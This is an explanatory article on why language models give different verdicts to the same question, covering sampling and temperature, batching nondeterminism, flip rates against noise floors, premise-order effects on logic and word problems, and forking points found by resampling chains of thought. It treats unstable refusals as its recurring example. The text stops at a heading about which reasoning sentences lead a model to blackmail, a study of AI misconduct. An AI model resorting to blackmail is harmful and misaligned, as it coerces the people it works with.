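# When different reasoning routes lead a language model to different verdicts

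## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on the route?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many recent models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A rollout is one complete response, including any reasoning. Its verdict is the conclusion a reader takes from it, such as an answer to a logic problem, a refusal, a moral judgment or a chosen action.

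A model does not always reach the same verdict on the same question. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a common door lock without the key. Locksmiths, hobbyists and burglars all want to know this, so the request is near the edge of what the model's training allows. The person sends the same words ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model refuses seven times and explains the method three times. These numbers are invented, but real cases look much the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran one request for a copyrighted passage 20 times at various settings and got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

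The model's verdict on the lock question depended on the route, so anyone who saw a single response would form a firm and possibly wrong idea of how the model handles that question. The route is everything that leads to a verdict apart from the substance of the question, namely how the input is laid out and which reasoning the model happens to write. Path dependence is a change of verdict that comes with a change of route while the question stays the same in substance.

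### One token at a time

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

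p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-service program with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
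| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. Only the temperature differs, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The software picks an action by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the program looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates the case if it falls in the next 0.202 of the range, and so on. More than a third of runs will therefore take an action other than the top-scoring one.

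A different pick matters mainly because the new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later score. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), someone asks who the British head of state is, and the model begins its reasoning with "The current year is". The answer will be Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024. Hardly any uncertainty is left by the time the model reaches the name, so a high probability on the final word is poor evidence of how easily the run could have gone the other way. Early tokens have the most text still to influence, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, call the resulting pattern in reasoning the "Beginning Lock-in Effect".

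Hydari and Iqbal point out that the network computes its scores deterministically as long as the text, the model and the details of the arithmetic stay fixed. The randomness comes from drawing each token according to those scores.

### Adding up the reasoning texts

The chance of a verdict, then, depends on all the reasoning the model might have written. Write z for one complete chain of thought. The probability of a verdict is

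P(verdict | prompt) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | prompt) × P(verdict | prompt, z)

The probability that a model reaches a verdict after reasoning is a sum over all the reasoning texts it could write. Each text contributes the probability that the model writes it multiplied by the probability that it leads to the verdict. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives this formula and distinguishes the total from the probability that the model gives the same verdict without reasoning first, which can be quite different.

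Take the lock request again and pretend that the model can write only two reasoning texts. One dwells on burglary. The model writes it with probability 0.75, and refuses 90 percent of the time after writing it. The other dwells on people locked out of their homes. It has probability 0.25, and a refusal follows only 10 percent of the time. So

P(refuse) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

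which is the seven in ten from the opening case.

We can calculate how much of the variation in the verdict comes from the reasoning. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Once the reasoning text is fixed, the variance drops to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever text it is. The difference of 0.12, a bit more than half the total, comes from which text the model happened to write. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, make a similar comparison on real refusals, using standard deviations instead of variances. In the extreme case, one chain of thought always ends in refusal and another always in an answer, so fixing the chain removes all the variation.

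Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different texts of just 20 tokens, and a chain of thought is far longer. Researchers instead estimate the probability by running the prompt many times and counting verdicts. They can also start from partway through a chain of thought. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) keep the first part of a chain and sample many endings for it, to track how the probability of each answer changes as the reasoning proceeds.

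The formula also separates two easily confused sources of variation, sampling and presentation. In sampling, the prompt and every probability in the formula stay the same, and only the draw differs from run to run. Presentation covers the order of the facts, the wording, the layout and the answer format. Changing any of these changes the prompt, so the probabilities can change too.

Suppose a reworded lock request makes the two reasoning texts equally likely. The probability of refusal is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Refusals have fallen from 70 percent to 50 percent because the rewording changed how often each text appears, while the probability of refusal after each text stayed the same. Running each wording once could not reveal this, because a refusal followed by an answer would be unsurprising even if the rewording had no effect.

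### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt often produces different text even when the temperature is set to 0. The temperature formula would have to divide by zero at that setting, so software usually skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding), which should produce the same text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the pseudo-random draws, is not always enough either.

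The trouble begins with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each value (floating-point arithmetic), so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it first subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so small discrepancies can easily arise.

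Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a chip that repeats exactly the same calculation will normally get the same result. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the main cause to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The last digits of one person's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually does no harm, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked, and the two runs then continue from different texts. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation.

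Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

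Both birthplaces are correct, so a different text need not mean a different verdict. How often the verdict changes at temperature 0 seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked four models to judge which of two answers was better, and repeated every comparison ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs on 0.13 percent of comparisons in one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 5 to 10 percent, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but considers rounding and batching likely causes.

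### Flip rates and the noise floor

Percentages like Ayyagari's are flip rates. In its plainest form, a flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for instance, compares each judge model's decision on a clean text with its decision on a noisy copy of the same text. When there are more than two runs, Ayyagari takes every possible pair of runs, counts the share of pairs that disagree, and averages over the items. Ten runs of the lock request make 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so the flip rate is 47 percent. (With a true refusal probability of exactly 0.7, the long-run figure would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent.)

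Larsen instead counts a request as flipped if even one run out of 20 differs from the others, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) has a similar measure for sets of paraphrases. Such figures grow with the number of runs, even when the model is no less stable. For example, if a model refuses a request 98 percent of the time, two runs will disagree about 4 percent of the time, but ten runs will contain at least one disagreement about 18 percent of the time.

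The noise floor is the flip rate between repeated runs of the same prompt. Any claim that a framing swayed a model has to rest on a comparison with that rate. In the lock example, where rewording cuts the refusal probability from 0.7 to 0.5, one run of each wording will give different verdicts 50 percent of the time. But two runs of the original wording already differ 42 percent of the time, and two runs of the new wording differ 50 percent of the time. So the flip rate can be high when the framing has had little effect, and a real shift of 20 points in the refusal rate may barely raise it above the noise floor. Comparing refusal rates over many runs of each wording would show that shift clearly.

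van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured a noise floor for moral verdicts on everyday quarrels, using four older models. Small surface edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent. The noise floor was 8.3 percent, so the surface edits look like noise and the change of viewpoint clearly doesn't. There is a wrinkle, however. The 8.3 percent counts any disagreement among three runs, and in a two-to-one split only two of the three pairs disagree. The floor for a single pair of runs is therefore closer to 5.5 percent, and the surface edits may have had some small effect after all.

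Comparing mismatched measures can mislead much more than that. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on choosing and filling in software commands at temperature 0. They report that harmless changes to the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns did. But they measured prompt changes by the spread across individual tasks and reruns by the spread of average scores over 150 tasks, and averages always vary less. Their other numbers allow a rough like-for-like comparison. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 1 percent of outcomes differ between two reruns and 3 to 4 percent between two wordings. For Llama 3.3 70B, both figures are typically about 1 percent. Wording therefore still has a larger effect than rerunning for Gemini, but by much less than the reported ratios.

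A flip in the verdict can be reasonable even when it is well above the noise floor. If the person with the lock question adds "I'm locked out of my own flat", the model has new information and may be right to answer where it refused before. Path dependence concerns only content-preserving changes of order, wording or format, which should not alter the right verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make this distinction in their experiment, where some edits have the narrator add a remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". They accept that the model may then reasonably change its verdict in response to the new detail.

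A change in how a story is told can be hard to separate from a change in the evidence it gives. Retelling a quarrel in the third person keeps the events but removes the narrator's own voice, which a careful human reader might take as evidence about the narrator. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and found the core conflict intact in every one. That is reassuring, but it can't show that nothing relevant was lost. Logic problems largely avoid this difficulty because the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them.

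## Does the order of the premises still change what models conclude?

The statements "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true, whatever their order. The leading language models of early 2024 often made mistakes when the order changed. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four of them logic puzzles made of nonsense words. Each puzzle had rules such as "If duve, then dax", facts such as "Alice is duve", and a conclusion that followed from them. The models, run at temperature 0, had to write out a proof of the conclusion, which counted as correct only if every step was valid.

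The researchers first listed the rules in the order in which a proof uses them, then shuffled them by different amounts. They measured the shuffling with Kendall's tau (τ), which checks every pair of rules against the proof order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Proof order has a τ of 1 and the exact reverse has a τ of −1. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, and with about a quarter of those reversed, τ is 0.5. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo on 200 puzzles that each needed twelve rules:

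| Order of the rules | Valid proof | Wrongly says the conclusion can't be proved | Uses a rule that isn't there | Uses an unproven fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (proof order) | 96.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| τ = −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Models clearly scored best with the rules in proof order, but more shuffling did not always lower their scores. GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules in exact reverse than with a quarter of the pairs swapped, perhaps because working backwards from the conclusion is also a sound way to find a proof. The score of Google's PaLM 2-L instead fell steadily, from 88 percent in proof order to 57.5 percent in reverse.

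The most common error was to use an unproven fact. Models tended to apply the rules in the order of the prompt, so when "if B then C" came first, a model might assert B without proof and continue. In the other main error, the model failed to find a path to the conclusion and declared that there was none. Only this second error clearly changes the verdict, since a proof that uses a made-up fact can still reach the right conclusion. GPT-4-turbo's rate of the second error rose by at most 10 points, about half of the largest drop in valid proofs.

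Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 grade-school word problems, each in its original form and with its sentences reordered. GPT-4-turbo solved 94.1 percent of the originals and 85.0 percent of the reordered versions. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples the money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem mentions only afterwards that Thomas lost 10 bills on the way home. Subtracting those 10 bills first gives the correct answer of 240 bills. All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. One of them subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290.

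Mistakes about the order of events made up 45 percent of GPT-4-turbo's failures on problems it had solved in their original form. Another 15 percent came from sentences that depend on a quantity that appears only later in the problem. These shares are rough because they are based on about 20 failures. A human reader might also misread the problem about Thomas's lost bills, because the order of sentences in a story usually matches the order of events. The word problems therefore isolate the effect of premise order less well than the logic puzzles do.

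The nine-point drop also overstates the effect of a typical reordering. To help rewrite the problems, the researchers ran a program that tried different sentence orders until a model failed. They could then use that order if it left the answer unchanged. A five-sentence problem whose final question stays last has 23 alternative orders. If a model had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on each, it would fail on at least one order in about 21 percent of such problems. The logic puzzles avoid this bias because the researchers set the amount of shuffling in advance.

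Premise order affected older models even when there were only two premises, though not in a consistent direction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of inference, versions of GPT-4o did better when the premise about the particular case came first, while versions of GPT-4 Turbo did worse.

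### Reordering and rewording

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) separated the effect of premise order from the effect of wording. Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people. Each premise compares two neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They reworded a premise by replacing it with its converse, "Bob is behind Amy".

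The table compares each original prompt with a second version across 1,800 problems. Both models date from 2025 and did little or no reasoning before answering.

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 flip rate | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again (noise floor) | 93.4% | 3.6% | 95.0% | 6.3% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 7.4% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| Half the premises reworded | 90.3% | 10.1% | 84.8% | 14.5% |
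| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 19.8% | 82.4% | 18.6% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 20.3% | 82.9% | 18.8% |

Jiang and Zhai report that reshuffling the premises alone changes the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every premise lowers accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

The small change in accuracy is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The premises of the original prompts were already in random order, so reshuffling them should leave average accuracy about the same however sensitive a model is to order. The flip rates are better evidence. Reshuffling roughly doubles the flip rate for GPT-4.1 and raises it by 2.6 points for GPT-5. With 1,800 pairs in each comparison, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. So order still affects what these models conclude, but much less than changing "in front of" to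 "behind" does.

Jiang and Zhai's experiment also differs from the 2024 one by Chen and colleagues, who found their largest gap between proof order and all other orders. Jiang and Zhai never listed the premises in proof order. Their question about the two ends of the line also allows a shortcut. Anyone who stands in front of somebody can't be last, so a single premise can settle the answer without any chain of reasoning.

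Other evidence suggests that wording matters more than order. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on logically equivalent versions of about 3,000 reasoning problems. Changes to the premises, such as reordering them, repeating one or adding an irrelevant one, altered 16 percent of verdicts. Replacing meaningful terms with abstract symbols, or restating the conclusion in an equivalent form, altered about 33 percent. Some restatements were odd, such as adding "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could to remove randomness, but they did not measure how often verdicts changed when the same problem was run again, so some of the 16 percent may be ordinary variation.

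### Flips that cancel out

Jiang and Zhai sort pairs of prompts by whether the model gets both right (R), both wrong (D) or exactly one right (U). A pair with one right answer adds half a point to average accuracy, so

average accuracy = R + U/2

agreement = R + D

In the main comparison, which reshuffles the premises and rewords a varying share of them, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 percent on the original prompts and 72.0 percent on the new versions. Of the 1,800 pairs, 278 went from right to wrong and 314 went from wrong to right. The verdict therefore flipped in almost a third of the pairs (U = 32.9 percent), but accuracy rose by only two points because the flips in the two directions nearly cancelled. The model got 982 pairs right both times (R = 54.6 percent) and 226 wrong both times (D = 12.6 percent).

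A large part of this is sampling noise. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the original prompt twice, its two answers differed 24.9 percent of the time, about three quarters as often as with the new versions. Noise accounts for a much smaller share of GPT-4.1's flips. Its answers differed on 12.1 percent of pairs with the new versions, compared with 3.6 percent when the original prompt was repeated. Across all six models in the main comparison, the new versions added 6 to 11 percentage points to the flip rate.

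Some of those extra flips may also be sampling noise. Jiang and Zhai measured the noise floor only on the original prompts, and a model's answers may vary more across repeated runs of the reworded ones.

### What more reasoning changes

Almost all of the disagreement disappeared when a newer model could reason before answering. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, at four reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it writes first.

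| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original / reworded, 4 to 1,024 people | Agreement | Accuracy, original / reworded, 2,048 people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% / 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% / 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% / 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% | 67.0% |

For lines of up to 1,024 people, the flip rate at medium effort was 1.6 percent, against a noise floor of 1.2 percent. Without reasoning, the flip rate was 20.8 percent and the noise floor was 9.7 percent. Reasoning therefore made the answers steadier from run to run and removed nearly all of the extra disagreement between versions. At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrote about 3,500 tokens of reasoning on the reworded problems, compared with about 2,100 on the originals.

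At 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67 percent, but the method of rewording also changed between 1,024 and 2,048 people. In the shorter problems, the reworded premises all described one continuous stretch at the back of the line. In the longest ones, each premise had an even chance of being reworded, so "in front of" and "behind" alternated irregularly along the whole line. Scattering the reworded premises makes a problem harder for the model even when the length stays the same. On the shorter problems, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning from 82.6 to 74.9 percent. Length alone probably explains only a small part of the drop, because the original prompts have the same form at every length and accuracy on them at high effort was still 94 percent for 2,048 people.

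The low-effort row shows why agreement isn't enough on its own. At 2,048 people, it has the highest agreement of the four settings, 82.5 percent, but its accuracy is close to chance. By the formulas above, GPT-5.4 got about half of the pairs right both times and about a third wrong both times.

Measured consistency also depends on whether the model finishes its answers. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same verdict both times in 99.9 percent of the pairs for which it completed both answers within 24,000 tokens. If unfinished answers count as disagreements, the figure falls to 75.4 percent.

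### Evidence and clauses in a different order

Results are less clear when a model has to read several passages of evidence. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, showing each question with its passages in six different orders. At least one of the six answers differed on 13 percent of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23 percent for ChatGPT 5.5 and 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. With six answers per question, some could differ by chance even if the order stayed the same, and the researchers measured how often this happens only for two Gemini models. On difficult medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers varied on 20 percent of items across six orders and on 11 percent across six runs of a single order.

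Here too, more reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a smaller test on the medical questions, a larger reasoning budget cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 41 to 28 percent. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that when a prompt contained both correct and conflicting evidence, reasoning models were generally less affected than other models by which came first.

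Some tasks are still extremely sensitive to order. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models processed many items in one prompt, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements. Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first. These arrangements positioned items by label, so they are more extreme than an ordinary shuffle.

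Shuffling the premises can even help. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on four families of satisfiability problems. Each problem lists clauses such as "a or b" and "not a or c", and the model must decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes every clause hold, and give such a choice if there is one. The paper compared a random clause order with the order in which a program had built each problem, which keeps related clauses together. The order made a statistically significant difference in every family.

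Shuffling helped in the family whose clauses force pairs of letters to have the same or opposite values. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that a run of related clauses can look like a pattern that isn't there, so the model commits to a wrong structure early, and that shuffling breaks up the run. Their explanation is a plausible reading of the models' written reasoning, but they didn't test it separately.

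For the satisfiable problems, the score depends on both the model's verdict and the true-or-false values it gives. On 20-clause problems from the same family, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B always gave the right verdict, "satisfiable", but gave a valid set of values only half the time. A change in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the verdict changed. Similarly, an invalid proof in the 2024 puzzles could still reach the right conclusion.

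In another family, the researchers moved one important clause to different places in the list and found no significant effect. They report that many models restate the problem as an unordered set of constraints before trying to solve it. This may also help explain why reasoning made GPT-5.4 so much steadier, since a model that writes before answering can reorder the premises as needed.

### Same answer, different internal state

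Models that cope well with reordering may still take the order into account. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs of this in 16 small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and the model must find G(F(3)), which is −2 whatever the order of the rules. Tao presented each of 100 problems in the same 50 orders and recorded the models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes the prompt.

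Tao then calculated how distinctly each model represents the different orders:

separation = variation between the averages for different orders / variation among problems in the same order

A model that ignored order completely would have a separation of zero, but models with greater separation tended to answer more accurately. The rank correlation between separation and accuracy, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly, was 0.86 for two-step problems with four distracting chains of rules and 0.73 with seven. It was 0.62 for three-step problems, but the evidence for those became inconclusive once Tao accounted for model size.

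Tao distinguishes answer invariance, where the answer stays the same across premise orders, from representation invariance, where the internal state does too. Answer invariance doesn't seem to require representation invariance. A model may even need to track each rule's position to find the right one, although a correlation across 16 models can't establish that. The measure may pick up differences in position that play no part in the reasoning. Tao also averaged accuracy over all the orders, which can hide flips, just as averaging did for GPT-5-mini.

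Jiang and Zhai produced the reverse combination in Qwen3-8B, another small model, by switching off four of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Agreement between the two versions of each problem rose from 81 to 93 percent, while accuracy on the originals fell from 64.5 to 59 percent. Training a model on reordered premises could also make its answers more consistent but less accurate if the training rewarded matching answers without checking that they were correct.

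## Where in the reasoning is the verdict settled?

GPT-5.4 became far steadier once it could reason before answering, so much of what decides a verdict must happen in the reasoning text. To find out where, researchers use prefix resampling. They take the first part of a chain of thought, called the prefix, and sample many endings for it.

They start with one finished response, keep its chain of thought up to the end of sentence i, and delete the rest. The model writes perhaps 100 new continuations from that point, and the researchers record the share that end in each verdict. Then they put sentence i + 1 back and do the same again, until the whole chain is in place. Here are invented results for one response to the lock request, which the model refuses 70 percent of the time:

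| Last sentence kept | Continuations that refuse |
|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 70% |
| "The user wants to open a door lock without its key." | 68% |
| "People lock themselves out all the time." | 40% |
| "But nothing here suggests that the door is theirs." | 95% |
| "I should suggest a locksmith instead." | 98% |

The doubt about whose door it is raises the share of refusals from 40 to 95 percent. A place like this, where the next few words sharply change the chances of each verdict, is called a forking point. A refusal was already almost certain before the model wrote the line about the locksmith, even though that line looks like the moment of decision.

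The sum over reasoning texts also works one sentence at a time, so the share before a sentence is the weighted average of the shares after every sentence the model could have written there. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove this for the chance that a final answer is correct. Suppose the model had a 30 percent chance of raising the doubt about the door. If x is the refusal rate when it writes something else, then

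0.40 = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × x

which makes x about 0.16. The same rule limits how likely a dramatic sentence can be. A sentence that lifts the share from 40 to 95 percent can have had at most a 42 percent chance of appearing, since 0.42 × 0.95 already comes to 0.40. A big jump therefore means that the model could easily have gone another way.

### Telling forks from noise

The idea of forking points comes from 2024 experiments by Bigelow and colleagues on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They resampled at every token instead of every sentence. At each position, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent and generated 30 continuations from it. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

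One task was to name an actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the model wrote "Mia", its continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. After that, they settled on Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. Other points where the likely answer changed were harder to predict. In an arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model followed the words "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis or with "by".

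A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63 percent of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, in 27 percent of those to grade-school mathematics problems, and in none of those to coin-flip puzzles. The test covers only the text the model wrote, but tokens it could have written instead can matter even where that text shows no abrupt change. On the coin-flip puzzles, the model had on average only a 20 percent chance of finishing a response without drawing a token that would have sharply changed the outcome.

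Small samples also produce jumps that aren't forks. If the true share is 50 percent at two neighbouring positions, and a researcher draws 20 continuations from each, the two measured shares will differ by 20 points or more over a quarter of the time. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the jitter comes from small samples, using two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. With 1,000 continuations per branch at every token, the curves became smooth almost everywhere and jumped only at a few forks. The disagreement between independent sets of samples shrank in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, as expected from chance alone. Quadrupling the samples therefore halves the noise but does not remove real forks.

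Testing fewer positions takes less compute but can miss the fork. With 30 samples per branch, checking every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks. Detecting the forks first and then pooling samples from neighbouring positions between them works better. At 30 samples and four-token spacing, pooling was as accurate as taking about 3.3 times as many samples without it. At the largest forks, however, pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts. These savings matter for using resampling in evaluations, which cover many prompts.

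### A bad start is hard to undo

Sun and colleagues measured the lock-in effect of early tokens on a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. They took the first 15 percent of the tokens from responses with right and wrong final answers, and had the models write eight continuations of each opening. They used small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1.

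Openings taken from wrong answers cut accuracy by up to 27.5 percent, and openings taken from right answers raised it by up to 20.2 percent. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 percent. The opening's effect was clear with 15 percent of the tokens fixed and levelled off at about 35 percent.

The opposite signs follow from the averaging rule. If openings matter at all, those that led to wrong answers must on average do worse than a fresh start, and those that led to right answers must do better. Sun and colleagues contribute a measurement of the effect's size, but the 27.5 percent is the largest drop among several models and tests, so a typical drop is smaller.

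Even the first word of the reasoning can change the answer. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made models from the same DeepSeek family begin their reasoning with different words. "Okay" tended to produce a long chain with checks and second thoughts, while "To" or "Let" led to a short, direct one. The choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20 percent and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

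Neither style is always better. In one example, a model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. Without a set opening word, it lost a digit while carrying and answered 116. When it began with "Okay", it did the sum two ways and got the correct answer, 146. But when a smaller model had to name the capital of Greece, it answered Athens after starting with "The" and reasoned its way to Thessaloniki after starting with "Okay".

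Nguyen and colleagues trace such forks to training examples that show one successful path without giving a reason for choosing it. They trained very small models on chains of equations that split into two branches, only one of which leads to the variable in question. When the training solutions started down the right branch without explanation, the models learned to choose a branch with great confidence, whether or not it was the right one. Shuffling the equations could change their choice, which is another effect of premise order. When the training solutions first gave a one-line reason for the branch, the models found the right answer within 32 attempts almost every time, however long they were trained. Without the reason, that success rate fell as training continued.

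### Forced answers and free continuations

Another way to find the turning point, which takes less computation, is to cut the chain after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The largest jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in Google's Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and re-checks that hardly affected the answer.

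Scalena and colleagues also altered 20 percent of the numbers in some of the chains. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95 percent of runs when the altered numbers came after the jump, and in 61 percent when they came before it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model could still read the intact early text when the late text was altered, but had no other text to rely on when the early text was altered. The jumps also look sharp partly because the researchers left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning and those where reasoning added little confidence.

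A forced answer can also differ from the one the model would reach if it continued reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took a small DeepSeek model at 90 points where it already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the false correction. Because the model nearly always recovered, the forced answers alone would overstate the sentence's effect on the final verdict.

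Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the model loses a correct answer without intervention. They sampled four continuations from each of 379 points in the reasoning where the model had the correct answer. All four kept it in 348 cases, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9 percent of new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. In a related finding, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a chain is cut partway and regenerated from there, the original answer is more likely to recur if it was correct.

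This is compatible with the lock-in that Sun and colleagues found. A model that has just worked out the right answer can return to its sound reasoning after one false sentence, but their models started from a failed attempt and had only that to build on. Sun and colleagues also used harder mathematics problems.

How early the answer appears seems to depend on the task. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small Qwen models solved grade-school word problems, and fewer than 4 percent of the correct answers were available after the first step, because the model has to do the sums to get the result. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), however, describes cases in which an open model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning. The reasoning that followed was often sound but had no effect on the answer.

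### Which sentences lead to blackmail

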